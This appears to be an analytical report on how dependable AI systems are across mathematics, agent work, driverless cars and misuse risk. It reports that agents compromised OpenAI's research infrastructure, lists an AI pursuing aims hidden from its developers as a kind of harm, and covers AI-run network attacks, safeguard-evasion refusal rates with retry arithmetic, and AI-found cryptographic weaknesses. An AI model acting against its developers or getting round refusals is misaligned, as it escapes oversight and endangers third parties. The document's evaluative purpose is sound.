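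Gans and Goldfarb's conclusions complicate the case for dependability. Automating one task changes how much a firm gains from automating the others. Automation may therefore be worthwhile only if a firm automates several tasks at once, so adoption can come in jumps even if the machines improve smoothly. Workers' income can also rise when a firm automates part of their job, because the tasks left to them become more valuable. Adding up the automation risk of separate tasks will therefore overestimate job losses when the tasks depend on each other.

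AI can raise output without being dependable at every step. But people still have to do the steps it can't do well, and those steps limit how much of a job a firm can hand over to it.

### When one success is enough

A customer-service agent creates value one customer at a time, and each failure affects somebody. But someone has to find a proof, an algorithm or the formula for a new material only once, and then everyone can use it. If people can recognise a success and throw away the failures, the average cost of one success is (A + C) / p, where A is the cost of an attempt, C is the cost of checking it and p is the success rate. If an attempt and a check together cost $35 and the success rate is 1%, a success costs about $3,500, which is far too much for a $200 task but very little for a result worth millions.

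Mathematics in 2026 has provided the clearest examples. The Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, is about rules that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Each rule has a Jacobian determinant, a quantity that shows whether the rule can be reversed near a given point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the rule can be reversed as a whole.

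In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that he had used the company's model Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. The counterexample turns three numbers into three others. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet three different inputs give the same output, so the input can't be recovered from that output alone.

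Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calls checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification", but finding it was much harder. For a polynomial map of this degree to have a constant Jacobian determinant, 1,329 equations have to hold at once, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thinks brute force was highly unlikely to find the counterexample. A good checker makes it easy to retry, but the system still needs a reasonable chance of producing something worth checking.

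*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the result with a proof-checking program, in an entry dated the day of the announcement. Mathematicians can now use the counterexample regardless of how often Fable had failed before or how much Alpöge had helped.

Most mathematics is harder to check than this. In February, OpenAI tried an internal model on the ten research problems of a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. In the cost model, expert review is closer to the $150 check than the $25 one, except that only a few people in the world may be qualified to do it.

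Mathematicians can avoid much of this work by writing proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Stroebl and colleagues count proof checkers among the few perfect checkers, because they don't accept invalid proofs. A person still has to check that the statement in Lean matches the original problem, but this is often much quicker than reading the proof.

Lean can also check proofs that nobody could read. In November, Alpöge announced that he had used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026).

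### What a low success rate cost OpenAI

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average computing time was equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

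*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The model made progress on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. It fully solved 63% of those 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. This is a very poor record by the standard of dependable success, but mathematicians have called the release one of the most important events in the history of their subject.

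The low success rate mattered little because the failures were cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost about the same, the whole project cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress. A mathematician might spend years on one of these problems and still not solve it.

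Checking was the harder part. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but nobody had yet gone through the whole set to confirm that the formal statements matched the original problems. That comparison can be a small job. For one of the most important results, about the Riemann zeta function, the paper is 199 pages long but the formal statement is only nine lines.

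OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error. The error broke the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mathematics is also a chain of tasks, and here one faulty step undermined three manuscripts. OpenAI also had to repair 14 other proofs, although Leech and colleagues consider this normal in advanced research.

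Only three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, but readers can't tell in advance which ones contain errors. Errors are most dangerous when new results depend on each other. The same release includes a solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. That solution relies on two other new results. A complete Lean proof of every result in such a chain would rule out sign errors like the one that led to the withdrawals.

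### Whether any success rate is enough for a breakthrough

Gregory Lewis, who has written about the difficulty of measuring AI progress, argues that the same improvement in a success rate can be worth very different amounts depending on the task. An autopilot may be useless until its success rate reaches the last fraction of a percent, while a system that makes scientific breakthroughs may be transformative at any success rate above zero, with a higher rate being a bonus.

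The cost model supports Lewis's contrast, although "any success rate" is slightly too strong. If a breakthrough is worth $10 million and each attempt costs $100 to run and check, the effort pays for itself as long as more than one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, but it would lose money at one in a million. Still, that threshold of 0.001% is so far below the 99% required for the unchecked task that there is no single standard for "useful" AI.

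Lewis's argument also depends on being able to recognise the breakthrough. Suppose that one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, so that the attempts cost about $1 million per success. If an automatic check accepts 10% of wrong answers, about 1,000 of them will pass along with the right one. If rejecting each one takes $10,000 of an expert's time, the reviewing alone will cost as much as the breakthrough is worth. In fields where testing an idea takes a year-long experiment, a system that has one brilliant idea in 10,000 may be of no practical use.

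Even a breakthrough that everyone recognises may take a long time to affect the economy. In *The Mathocalypse*, a post about the October release, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical uses for any of the results. He expects some to come once mathematicians understand the new ideas and apply them, or leave that work to AI as well.

Turning a discovery into a product usually requires dependability. An AI system might need to design a better battery only once, but a factory then has to make millions of them without any catching fire.

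## How agents perform on real work

To apply the cost model, a firm needs to know how often an agent will succeed at the firm's own work. Benchmark scores are a weak guide because benchmark tasks are usually self-contained and easy to mark. In 2026 several organisations tested agents on work that people needed done, and the agents did much worse than their benchmark scores suggested.

### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

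The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report of 18 November on how coding agents are speeding up the company's research. OpenAI estimated how often agents finished a delegated task unassisted. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two sizes of task:

| Time the task would take a person | March | October |
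|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had done on the shorter ones in March.

OpenAI had described an earlier version of its method in September in another post, *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), where it also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". An AI agent classified each task as a success or a failure. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and grouped the rest by the estimated time a human would need.

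OpenAI updated the method for November. If the new version works similarly, it may overstate the agents' success somewhat, because outcomes are probably clearest on tasks that are easy to check, and agents tend to be best at those. The classifier can also be wrong. If it counts one in ten failed tasks as successes, a measured success rate of 46% means a true rate of 40%.

The November figures count only unassisted success. In the six months before the September post, humans had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks. Counting every task that ended well would therefore have more than doubled the agents' success rate.

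Agents were also far more dependable at some kinds of work than at others. Between 1 August and 18 October, they succeeded without help at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. A researcher who knows these differences can safely delegate much more than the averages suggest.

This variation makes the trend hard to interpret, because researchers may have changed what they delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, and never improve. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of delegated tasks and the rest are coding, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47%.

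Something like this may have happened, since OpenAI's September post listed monitoring among the uses of agents that had grown notably since January. But researchers had also begun to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would have made agents look worse than they were. Grouping tasks by how long they take a human removes only part of this effect, because two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. To find out how much of the rise came from better models, OpenAI would need to give new agents the same tasks it gave the old ones.

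Researchers value these agents highly even though the agents fail more than half the time on tasks of two hours or more. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Interviewees complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement, but they also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, and such insights are useful even if the agent can't produce them reliably.

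### The gap between benchmarks and company data

Naam, a writer on technology, used OpenAI's data to argue that benchmark trends are badly misleading about real work. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score. Naam used a model's score on the index to estimate its time horizon on METR's tasks at an 80% success rate, then compared that estimate with the model's 80% time horizon on real tasks inside the company that made it.

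For the same models, the benchmark estimate was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam estimated that the strongest model from any developer had an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal time horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

We can check the OpenAI figure roughly by fitting METR's logistic curve to the published success rates, using the middle of each band of task length:

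| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 16 minutes for October is close to Naam's figure of 12. The table also fits Naam's claim that OpenAI's 80% time horizon has grown much more slowly than the benchmark trend predicts. The 50% time horizon more than doubled in seven months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed.

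But an 80% figure is fragile when it comes from a curve through two points that are both below 50%. If agents had succeeded at 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the estimated 80% time horizon would have been 36 minutes, more than twice as long, even though the agents had done worse. The 50% time horizon would have changed by only about ten minutes. So the data are good evidence that agents' 50% time horizon on OpenAI's own work was a few hours at most, but much weaker evidence of how short a task must be for agents to do it dependably.

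One of the three objections Naam responds to is that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure. Converting a score on the index into a time horizon adds error, and METR's own tasks can't confirm the result for the strongest models. But there is a gap even without the index. In early 2026, METR measured an 80% time horizon of just over one hour for Claude Opus 4.6. That is about five times the internal figure that Naam's ratio implies for OpenAI, even though the OpenAI figure comes several months and several models later.

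Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could explain part of the 133-fold and 177-fold gaps, which compare those two companies with the best model from any company. It can't explain the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, because those compare each company's models with their own benchmark scores.

Anthropic has not published comparable data, which Naam considers irresponsible. The company does report that its model Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the figure is not a rate of unassisted success. Claude also supplied some of the ratings used to produce the figure.

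The remaining objection is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask for an analysis of data that no longer exists, or for a fix to a problem in somebody else's system. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the agents' success rates on the others would be 57.5% and 43.75%, and the 80% time horizon would rise from 16 minutes to about 44. This correction is substantial, but most of the gap would remain.

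A difference in how METR and OpenAI measure task length may explain more. METR's testers were new to the material, and newcomers to METR's own software took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who already know the code, a task it rates at 12 minutes could be one to three and a half hours long on METR's scale.

Together with a fifth of tasks being impossible, this would account for a 13- to 48-fold gap. Naam's ratios therefore don't prove that agents are 33 times worse at real work than at benchmarks, but they show that nobody should read a time horizon on METR's chart as the length of job an experienced employee could hand over to an agent.

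Google also describes its own progress cautiously. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and says that some parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

### Work that Epoch AI does itself

OpenAI's figures depend on an automatic judge, but Epoch AI had people mark agents' work by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a set of tasks that Epoch does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

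*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tested six models in November and none met its employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

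A model can average 82% without completing any task to the required standard, because the average includes partial credit, while an employee's work has to be good enough as a whole. If a report has ten requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten only about 14% of the time. Models can therefore improve a lot on such a scale before they complete any tasks to the required standard, and then quite suddenly start completing many.

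How far the work falls short matters to anyone willing to repair it. A draft that meets 82% of the requirements may save an employee hours if the missing parts are easy to add, but may save little time if the model missed the main finding and someone has to redo the analysis to find it.

Epoch's test is strong evidence that these models could not replace its staff in November. It is weaker evidence about how often they would succeed at other work, because the tasks come from one small research organisation with demanding standards. Marking by hand takes a lot of labour, so it is expensive to repeat each task often enough to measure consistency. However, Epoch's researchers can explain in detail what was wrong with a piece of work, which a success rate does not show.

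### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) covers a much wider range of work. It tests whether AI agents can complete paid freelance projects from beginning to end. The 240 projects include architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps, and are worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average.

For each project, human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the standard as work a paying client would accept.

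The best agent reached 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the results from about eight months later:

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the previous leader | 4.17% |

The best score rose more than sixfold, from about six projects to about 39. Part of the increase may come from the software around the models, which the Center for AI Safety improved for the newer tests. With 240 projects, chance could move the top score by four or five percentage points in either direction, which is too little to explain the rise. Developers have released stronger models since, so 16.1% probably understates what agents could do by December.

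A success rate of 16% is low, but it could already be useful to some clients. Suppose that an attempt at a $600 project costs $10 and checking whether the result is acceptable costs $50. Under the cost model, the agent needs to succeed on 10% of projects to be worth trying before hiring a freelancer. Fable 5 would pass that threshold and Opus 4.8 would just miss it.

The automation rate is an average, so it doesn't show whether Fable 5 would complete the same 39 projects every time or has a modest chance of completing each of a hundred projects. It also covers jobs with little in common, so an agency that makes only audio clips or only floor plans would have to test the agent on its own kind of project.

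The test also leaves out the discussion and revision that are part of freelance work. Clients often don't know exactly what they want until they see a first version, and a good freelancer asks questions and makes changes. An agent might do better on these projects if it could do the same.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are where engineers have tried longest to turn impressive demonstrations into dependable service. In 1995, two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98% of the way while they worked the pedals. In 2005, five vehicles with nobody aboard finished a 132-mile desert race held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the previous year's race, no vehicle had got further than eight miles.

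Google began its own driverless car project in 2009, and in 2015 it sent a blind man around Austin, Texas, alone in one of its cars. But Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, did not open a driverless service to the general public in the suburbs of Phoenix until October 2020, 25 years after the drive across America. The journalist Timothy B. Lee made a bet in 2010 about how soon driverless cars would arrive, and it took until 2026 to settle.

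The delay makes more sense given how rarely human drivers fail. A car that steers itself for 98% of a 2,850-mile journey still needs a human for more than 50 miles. American drivers have a fatal crash roughly once in every 80 million miles. By the 3/n formula for trials without a failure, a company would need about 240 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its cars are at least as safe by this measure.

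Waymo had driven about 127 million miles without anyone behind the wheel by September 2025. Its researchers compared the first 56.7 million of those miles with human driving in the same cities and found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury. This is the company's own analysis, and it applies only to the places and conditions in which Waymo chose to operate. Still, a claim of dependable success requires this kind of evidence, and no software agent has a comparable record.

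By the end of 2025, Waymo was providing hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in several American cities, though remote staff could still guide the cars when they got stuck. That December, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights and many Waymo cars stopped in the streets at the same time, which shows that cars running the same software can fail together.

### How far the comparison applies to software

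Most office work differs from driving mainly because workers can undo many of their errors. A programmer can run an agent on a copy of the code, test the result and discard it if it's wrong. A self-driving car can't undo a collision by trying the junction again.

Software agents should therefore be useful at much lower success rates than self-driving cars, and OpenAI's experience suggests that they are. Its researchers heavily use agents that finish fewer than half of the longer tasks alone. The nearest equivalent in cars is driver assistance, which millions of people used and supervised themselves well before anyone could hail a driverless car.

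A dependable software agent could also spread faster than a dependable self-driving car. Waymo has to buy vehicles, prepare for each new city and often obtain permits. A company that has built an agent can offer it to customers worldwide on the same day.

But the comparison with cars holds for software that acts on the world before anybody checks it. An agent can't take back a payment to a fraudster or an email with a patient's records. Failures can also disrupt a company that is used to handling them. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy. For agents with that kind of access, the long wait for driverless cars may be a fair guide to how much evidence people should ask for.

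Driving also shows how long rare situations can delay a product. A customer-service agent may handle refunds perfectly until someone asks for one on behalf of a relative who has died. If the agent can recognise such cases and pass them to a person, the company can use it long before it can handle everything. Waymo's remote staff do a similar job. The ability to tell when an answer is doubtful is therefore especially valuable, but it is one of the abilities that had not improved on GAIA in the Princeton tests.

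### Why adoption has been slow

Low dependability is only one possible reason AI has changed the economy less than its benchmark results led people to expect. The other reasons matter to the dispute because making agents more reliable would not help much if something else is holding them back.

Rabanser and colleagues blame unreliability. If they are right, firms should adopt agents first where work is easy to check and errors are easy to undo, and leave other work to people. The heavy use of coding agents fits this explanation. But the explanation has limits, because a success rate below 50% does not by itself prevent people from using agents heavily. The Rundown AI reports that by October, agents at OpenAI were running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day.

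Another explanation is that benchmark tasks are not typical of ordinary work, so agents were never as good at it as their scores implied. According to Hong and colleagues, developers often design benchmarks to compare new models with old ones, not with people. They choose tasks that are easy to grade, and sometimes train models specifically for the test. Naam makes a similar point about tasks that a program can grade, and credits METR with trying to correct the problem, most recently in the update by Kinniment and colleagues.

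The Epoch results support this explanation. Two models that roughly tied on an index of benchmarks were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. The models in Epoch's test also fell short on every task. If agents were simply inconsistent, each would sometimes do excellent work, and firms could pick out the good results.

Agents may also fail because they lack context. An employee knows which customer is difficult, why the team abandoned last year's plan and whom to ask about an odd figure in a spreadsheet. Much of this is not written down, so a more intelligent model would not know it either. METR's comparison of contractors with maintainers suggests how much context helps even skilled people. A firm can test this explanation cheaply by giving the same agent better documents and wider access and seeing whether its success rate rises, though wider access also increases the damage the agent can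 do.

The last explanation is that organisations change slowly. Managers have to decide who is responsible for an agent's mistakes, connect the agent to old systems, satisfy lawyers and retrain staff. On this view, adoption would keep rising for years even if nobody released another model. Slow change may explain why an insurance company uses the same models so much less than an AI company does, but it can't explain the results at OpenAI or Epoch, where people who wanted agents to succeed tested them directly and still found them lacking.

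These causes also reinforce each other. OpenAI expects that as agents take over some parts of research, the parts hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and limit progress. The same could happen in any firm. If an agent writes reports in minutes but a manager still needs a week to approve each one, a more dependable agent will speed up the work only if the manager trusts it enough to stop reading every page.

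## When a rare success or a rare failure is enough for harm

A company can wait until an agent is dependable before relying on it, but an attacker may be able to use one that usually fails. AI can therefore become dangerous at a success rate that would make it useless for most jobs. It can also be dangerous at a very high success rate, if a rare failure does enough damage. The standard that matters depends on how the harm comes about:

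- **Misuse.** Someone uses an AI system to harm others. One success in many attempts may be enough.
- **Accidents.** A system makes a serious mistake while doing legitimate work. One failure in many uses may be enough.
- **Action against developers.** A system pursues an aim that its developers would stop if they noticed. It may need to go unnoticed for months, or only long enough to do one thing.

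### Why an attacker may need only one success

The argument that rare successes are dangerous has four premises:

1. Attackers can try again after a failure.
2. Failed attempts cost them little.
3. One success does the damage.
4. Defenders have to stop every attempt.

Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of carrying out an attack each time someone tries. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 300 is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. An evaluator who made only ten attempts would have about a 90% chance of seeing no success, and might wrongly report that the system could not carry out the attack. If these assumptions are right, people assessing danger should use pass@k for a large k, because a patient attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds.

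Retrying helps less if the system always fails against a particular target. But a criminal who wants money from anybody can move on to another target. If an agent can break into one network in a hundred and never into the others, 300 attempts on a single network have a 1% chance of success, while one attempt on each of 300 networks has a 95% chance. An attacker who wants one company's secrets can't switch targets.

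### When failed attempts are costly

Failures can cost an attacker a great deal. The target may notice and close the hole, the police may make an arrest, or an AI company may ban the account. Suppose each failed attempt has a 5% chance of ending the campaign. The attacker's chance of succeeding before that happens is:

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d is the chance that a failure ends the campaign. With p at 1% and d at 5%, the result is 0.01/0.0595, or about 17%, even if the attacker is willing to try forever. The table gives the result for other values:

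| Success rate per attempt | 1% of failures end the campaign | 5% do | 20% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 17% | 5% |
| 10% | 92% | 69% | 36% |
| 50% | 99% | 95% | 83% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 99% | 98% |

Attackers also need dependability when a failure can end their campaign. If a fifth of failures do, and the attacker otherwise keeps trying, raising the success rate per attempt from 1% to 50% raises the chance of eventual success from 5% to 83%. Someone who knows only that a system has succeeded once can't tell whether its success rate is closer to 1% or 50%.

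These figures are for one attacker. If ten attackers act independently and each has a 17% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 84%. A company might reasonably accept the risk from a single attacker, but a government responsible for the whole country could not. An attacker who can make all 300 attempts at once also avoids most of the penalty, because nobody has time to respond to the early failures.

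Attacks that require many steps are harder. If an agent succeeds at each of ten steps 80% of the time and can't repeat any of them, it will complete all ten only 11% of the time. One retry at each step would raise this to 66%, and two retries to 92%. The chance of success therefore depends heavily on whether the attacker can repeat a failed step without anyone noticing.

The fourth premise is too simple, because a long attack also gives defenders more chances to detect it. If each of ten steps has a 10% chance of setting off an alarm, the attacker gets through all ten unnoticed only about 35% of the time. Defenders can miss the first nine steps and still stop the attack at the tenth.

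Attackers, like firms, have to recognise a success. This is easy when the aim is to open a file, but it can be hard when a failed attempt looks like a successful one. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes how researchers at the security firm VulnCheck review published code that supposedly exploits software flaws. Fake AI-written examples are now common for well-known flaws, and the reviewers most often reject an entry because it contains no exploit code. Criminals who collect such code have to filter out the same worthless entries.

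### Simulated attacks on computer networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how often agents complete whole attacks. It builds simulated networks called cyber ranges, in which an agent has to plan an attack and carry out every step without human help. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them.

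In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI has since published results for newer models and harder ranges:

| Reported | Range | Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
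| May | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

In April, the choice of standard made a large difference. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, so it was not dependable. But by the pass@k formula, it had about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

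By December, the choice of standard hardly mattered for this kind of test. Zero Energy is harder than the earlier ranges, and AISI did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models still succeeded in every completed run. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a success rate of at least 78%, by the 95% limit used earlier for clean records. People who had treated the three successes in April as a warning were proved right within eight months.

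The attacks were also cheap. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. If a model succeeded only 1% of the time at that price, each success would cost about $16,800, which many criminal groups could afford.

AISI's earlier research also suggests that a failure may only mean that the evaluator stopped too soon. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models with different computing budgets. Each tenfold increase in computing improved performance by a similar amount, and the researchers did not see the gains level off. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time or different prompts.

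However, none of these tests measured how failures would harm a real attacker. AISI said its earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalties for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had automatic security controls, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching and responding. A set-up mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The 12 successes therefore show that GPT-6.2 Astra can dependably attack this network when no security team is defending it.

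A test by Irregular, a company that evaluates the security risks of AI models, suggests how much that condition matters. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in 100% of simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored only 52% at evading detection, compared with 51% for the older model. If an attack required five separate evasions, each with an independent 52% chance of success, all five would succeed less than 4% of the time. GPT-6 Astra also did not succeed against fully hardened targets. These results suggest that models have become dependable at attacking faster than at avoiding detection.

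AISI and Irregular were measuring what the models can do, and AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse. For an ordinary user, a refusal is another way to fail. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each try had an independent 8.5% chance of getting an answer, ten tries would produce at least one answer 59% of the time. But OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so an attacker's chances may get worse with every try. Nobody can impose such limits on a model that people download and run on their own machines.

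### A weakness in a signature scheme

The argument from rare success applies better to searching for a weakness in cryptography than to breaking into a network. The search happens in private, so no defender sees the failures. Once someone finds a weakness, anyone who knows about it can use it, however many attempts came before.

Digital signatures show that a message or program comes from its supposed author. HAWK is a signature scheme that researchers, including some at Leiden University, designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. Experts had examined it for two years in a US government competition to choose new standards.

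Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Claude Mythos Preview found it with occasional guidance from one researcher, who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the estimated work needed to recover a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

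Several copies of the model worked on the problem together. One rejected the key idea too early, while another found a way to make it work. A single attempt could easily have ended with the rejection, so trying more than once helped in this case.

Anthropic's other main result shows that evaluators can miss a capability if they stop after early failures. Researchers asked Claude to improve attacks on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. At first Claude found nothing and concluded that improvement was practically impossible. After the researchers urged it to look for new ideas, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

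Neither attack threatened anyone's data. No one was using HAWK yet, and its larger keys are still impractical to break. The AES attack works only on a weakened version of the cipher. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the problem before publishing it. A rare success in cryptography helps whoever achieves it first, and that may be someone trying to improve a standard before people depend on it.

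Checking the results also mattered. The researchers could run the HAWK attack from beginning to end and see that it worked. Claude produced the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. An attacker with a hundred plausible but untested ideas could face a similar delay.

### More software flaws, but few that attackers use

Figures on software flaws show a wide gap between finding a weakness and using it to do harm. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by 13 November. By another count, 48,150 were published in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

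Attackers have continued to exploit about 1.4% of flaws. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the share was about 1% in July for flaws that AI discovered. Attackers evidently did not turn most of the new discoveries into attacks, which counts against the idea that finding a flaw is enough to cause harm.

But if the number of flaws doubles and attackers still exploit 1.4% of them, the number of exploited flaws also doubles. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) uses a much lower count but also shows an increase. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about two thirds higher than the 2025 total.

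Google attributes the increase mainly to attackers who quickly exploit flaws that software makers have already announced and fixed. Exploiting these flaws is easier than finding new ones, because attackers can learn from the announcement where to look. Google's explanation suggests that many victims could have protected themselves by updating sooner.

The 1.4% figure is the share of flaws that criminals have exploited, not the success rate of their attacks. They may never have tried to use most of the other flaws, and they may still exploit some of the newest ones. The figure shows that attackers have more flaws available than they use. They may be limited by the labour of turning a flaw into a working attack, and if AI can do that work cheaply and dependably, the share could rise.

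### Trials of novices in the laboratory

The argument from rare success is harder to make in biology, because laboratory work is slow, materials cost money, and it may be unclear why an experiment failed. Researchers have run randomised trials of whether AI helps people with little training do this work.

Language models clearly help novices with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems relevant to both medicine and weapons. Novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on some tasks.

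In a real laboratory, the benefit was much smaller. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, a set of tasks that stand in for working with viruses. Half could use the leading models of mid-2025, without some of the usual safety filters, and half had only the internet. Over eight weeks, 5.2% of the group with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it.

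That is four people against five, so the trial can't show whether AI affected completion. The researchers combined results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

The trial is relevant to two premises of the argument from rare success. Participants could try each task as often as they liked, but most still ran out of time, so unlimited retries help less when each attempt takes days. A few novices in both groups did finish, however, and if many people tried, even a modest increase in each person's chance would add to the number who succeeded. The tasks covered only part of what an actual attack would require, so these rates don't measure a novice's chance of carrying one out.

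The gap between the two kinds of trial might mean that laboratory work depends on practical skill that nobody can learn from text. In a METR (2026) note, one of the people who ran the laboratory trial contrasts it with a test in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions. By that test, novices already had expert-level help with troubleshooting.

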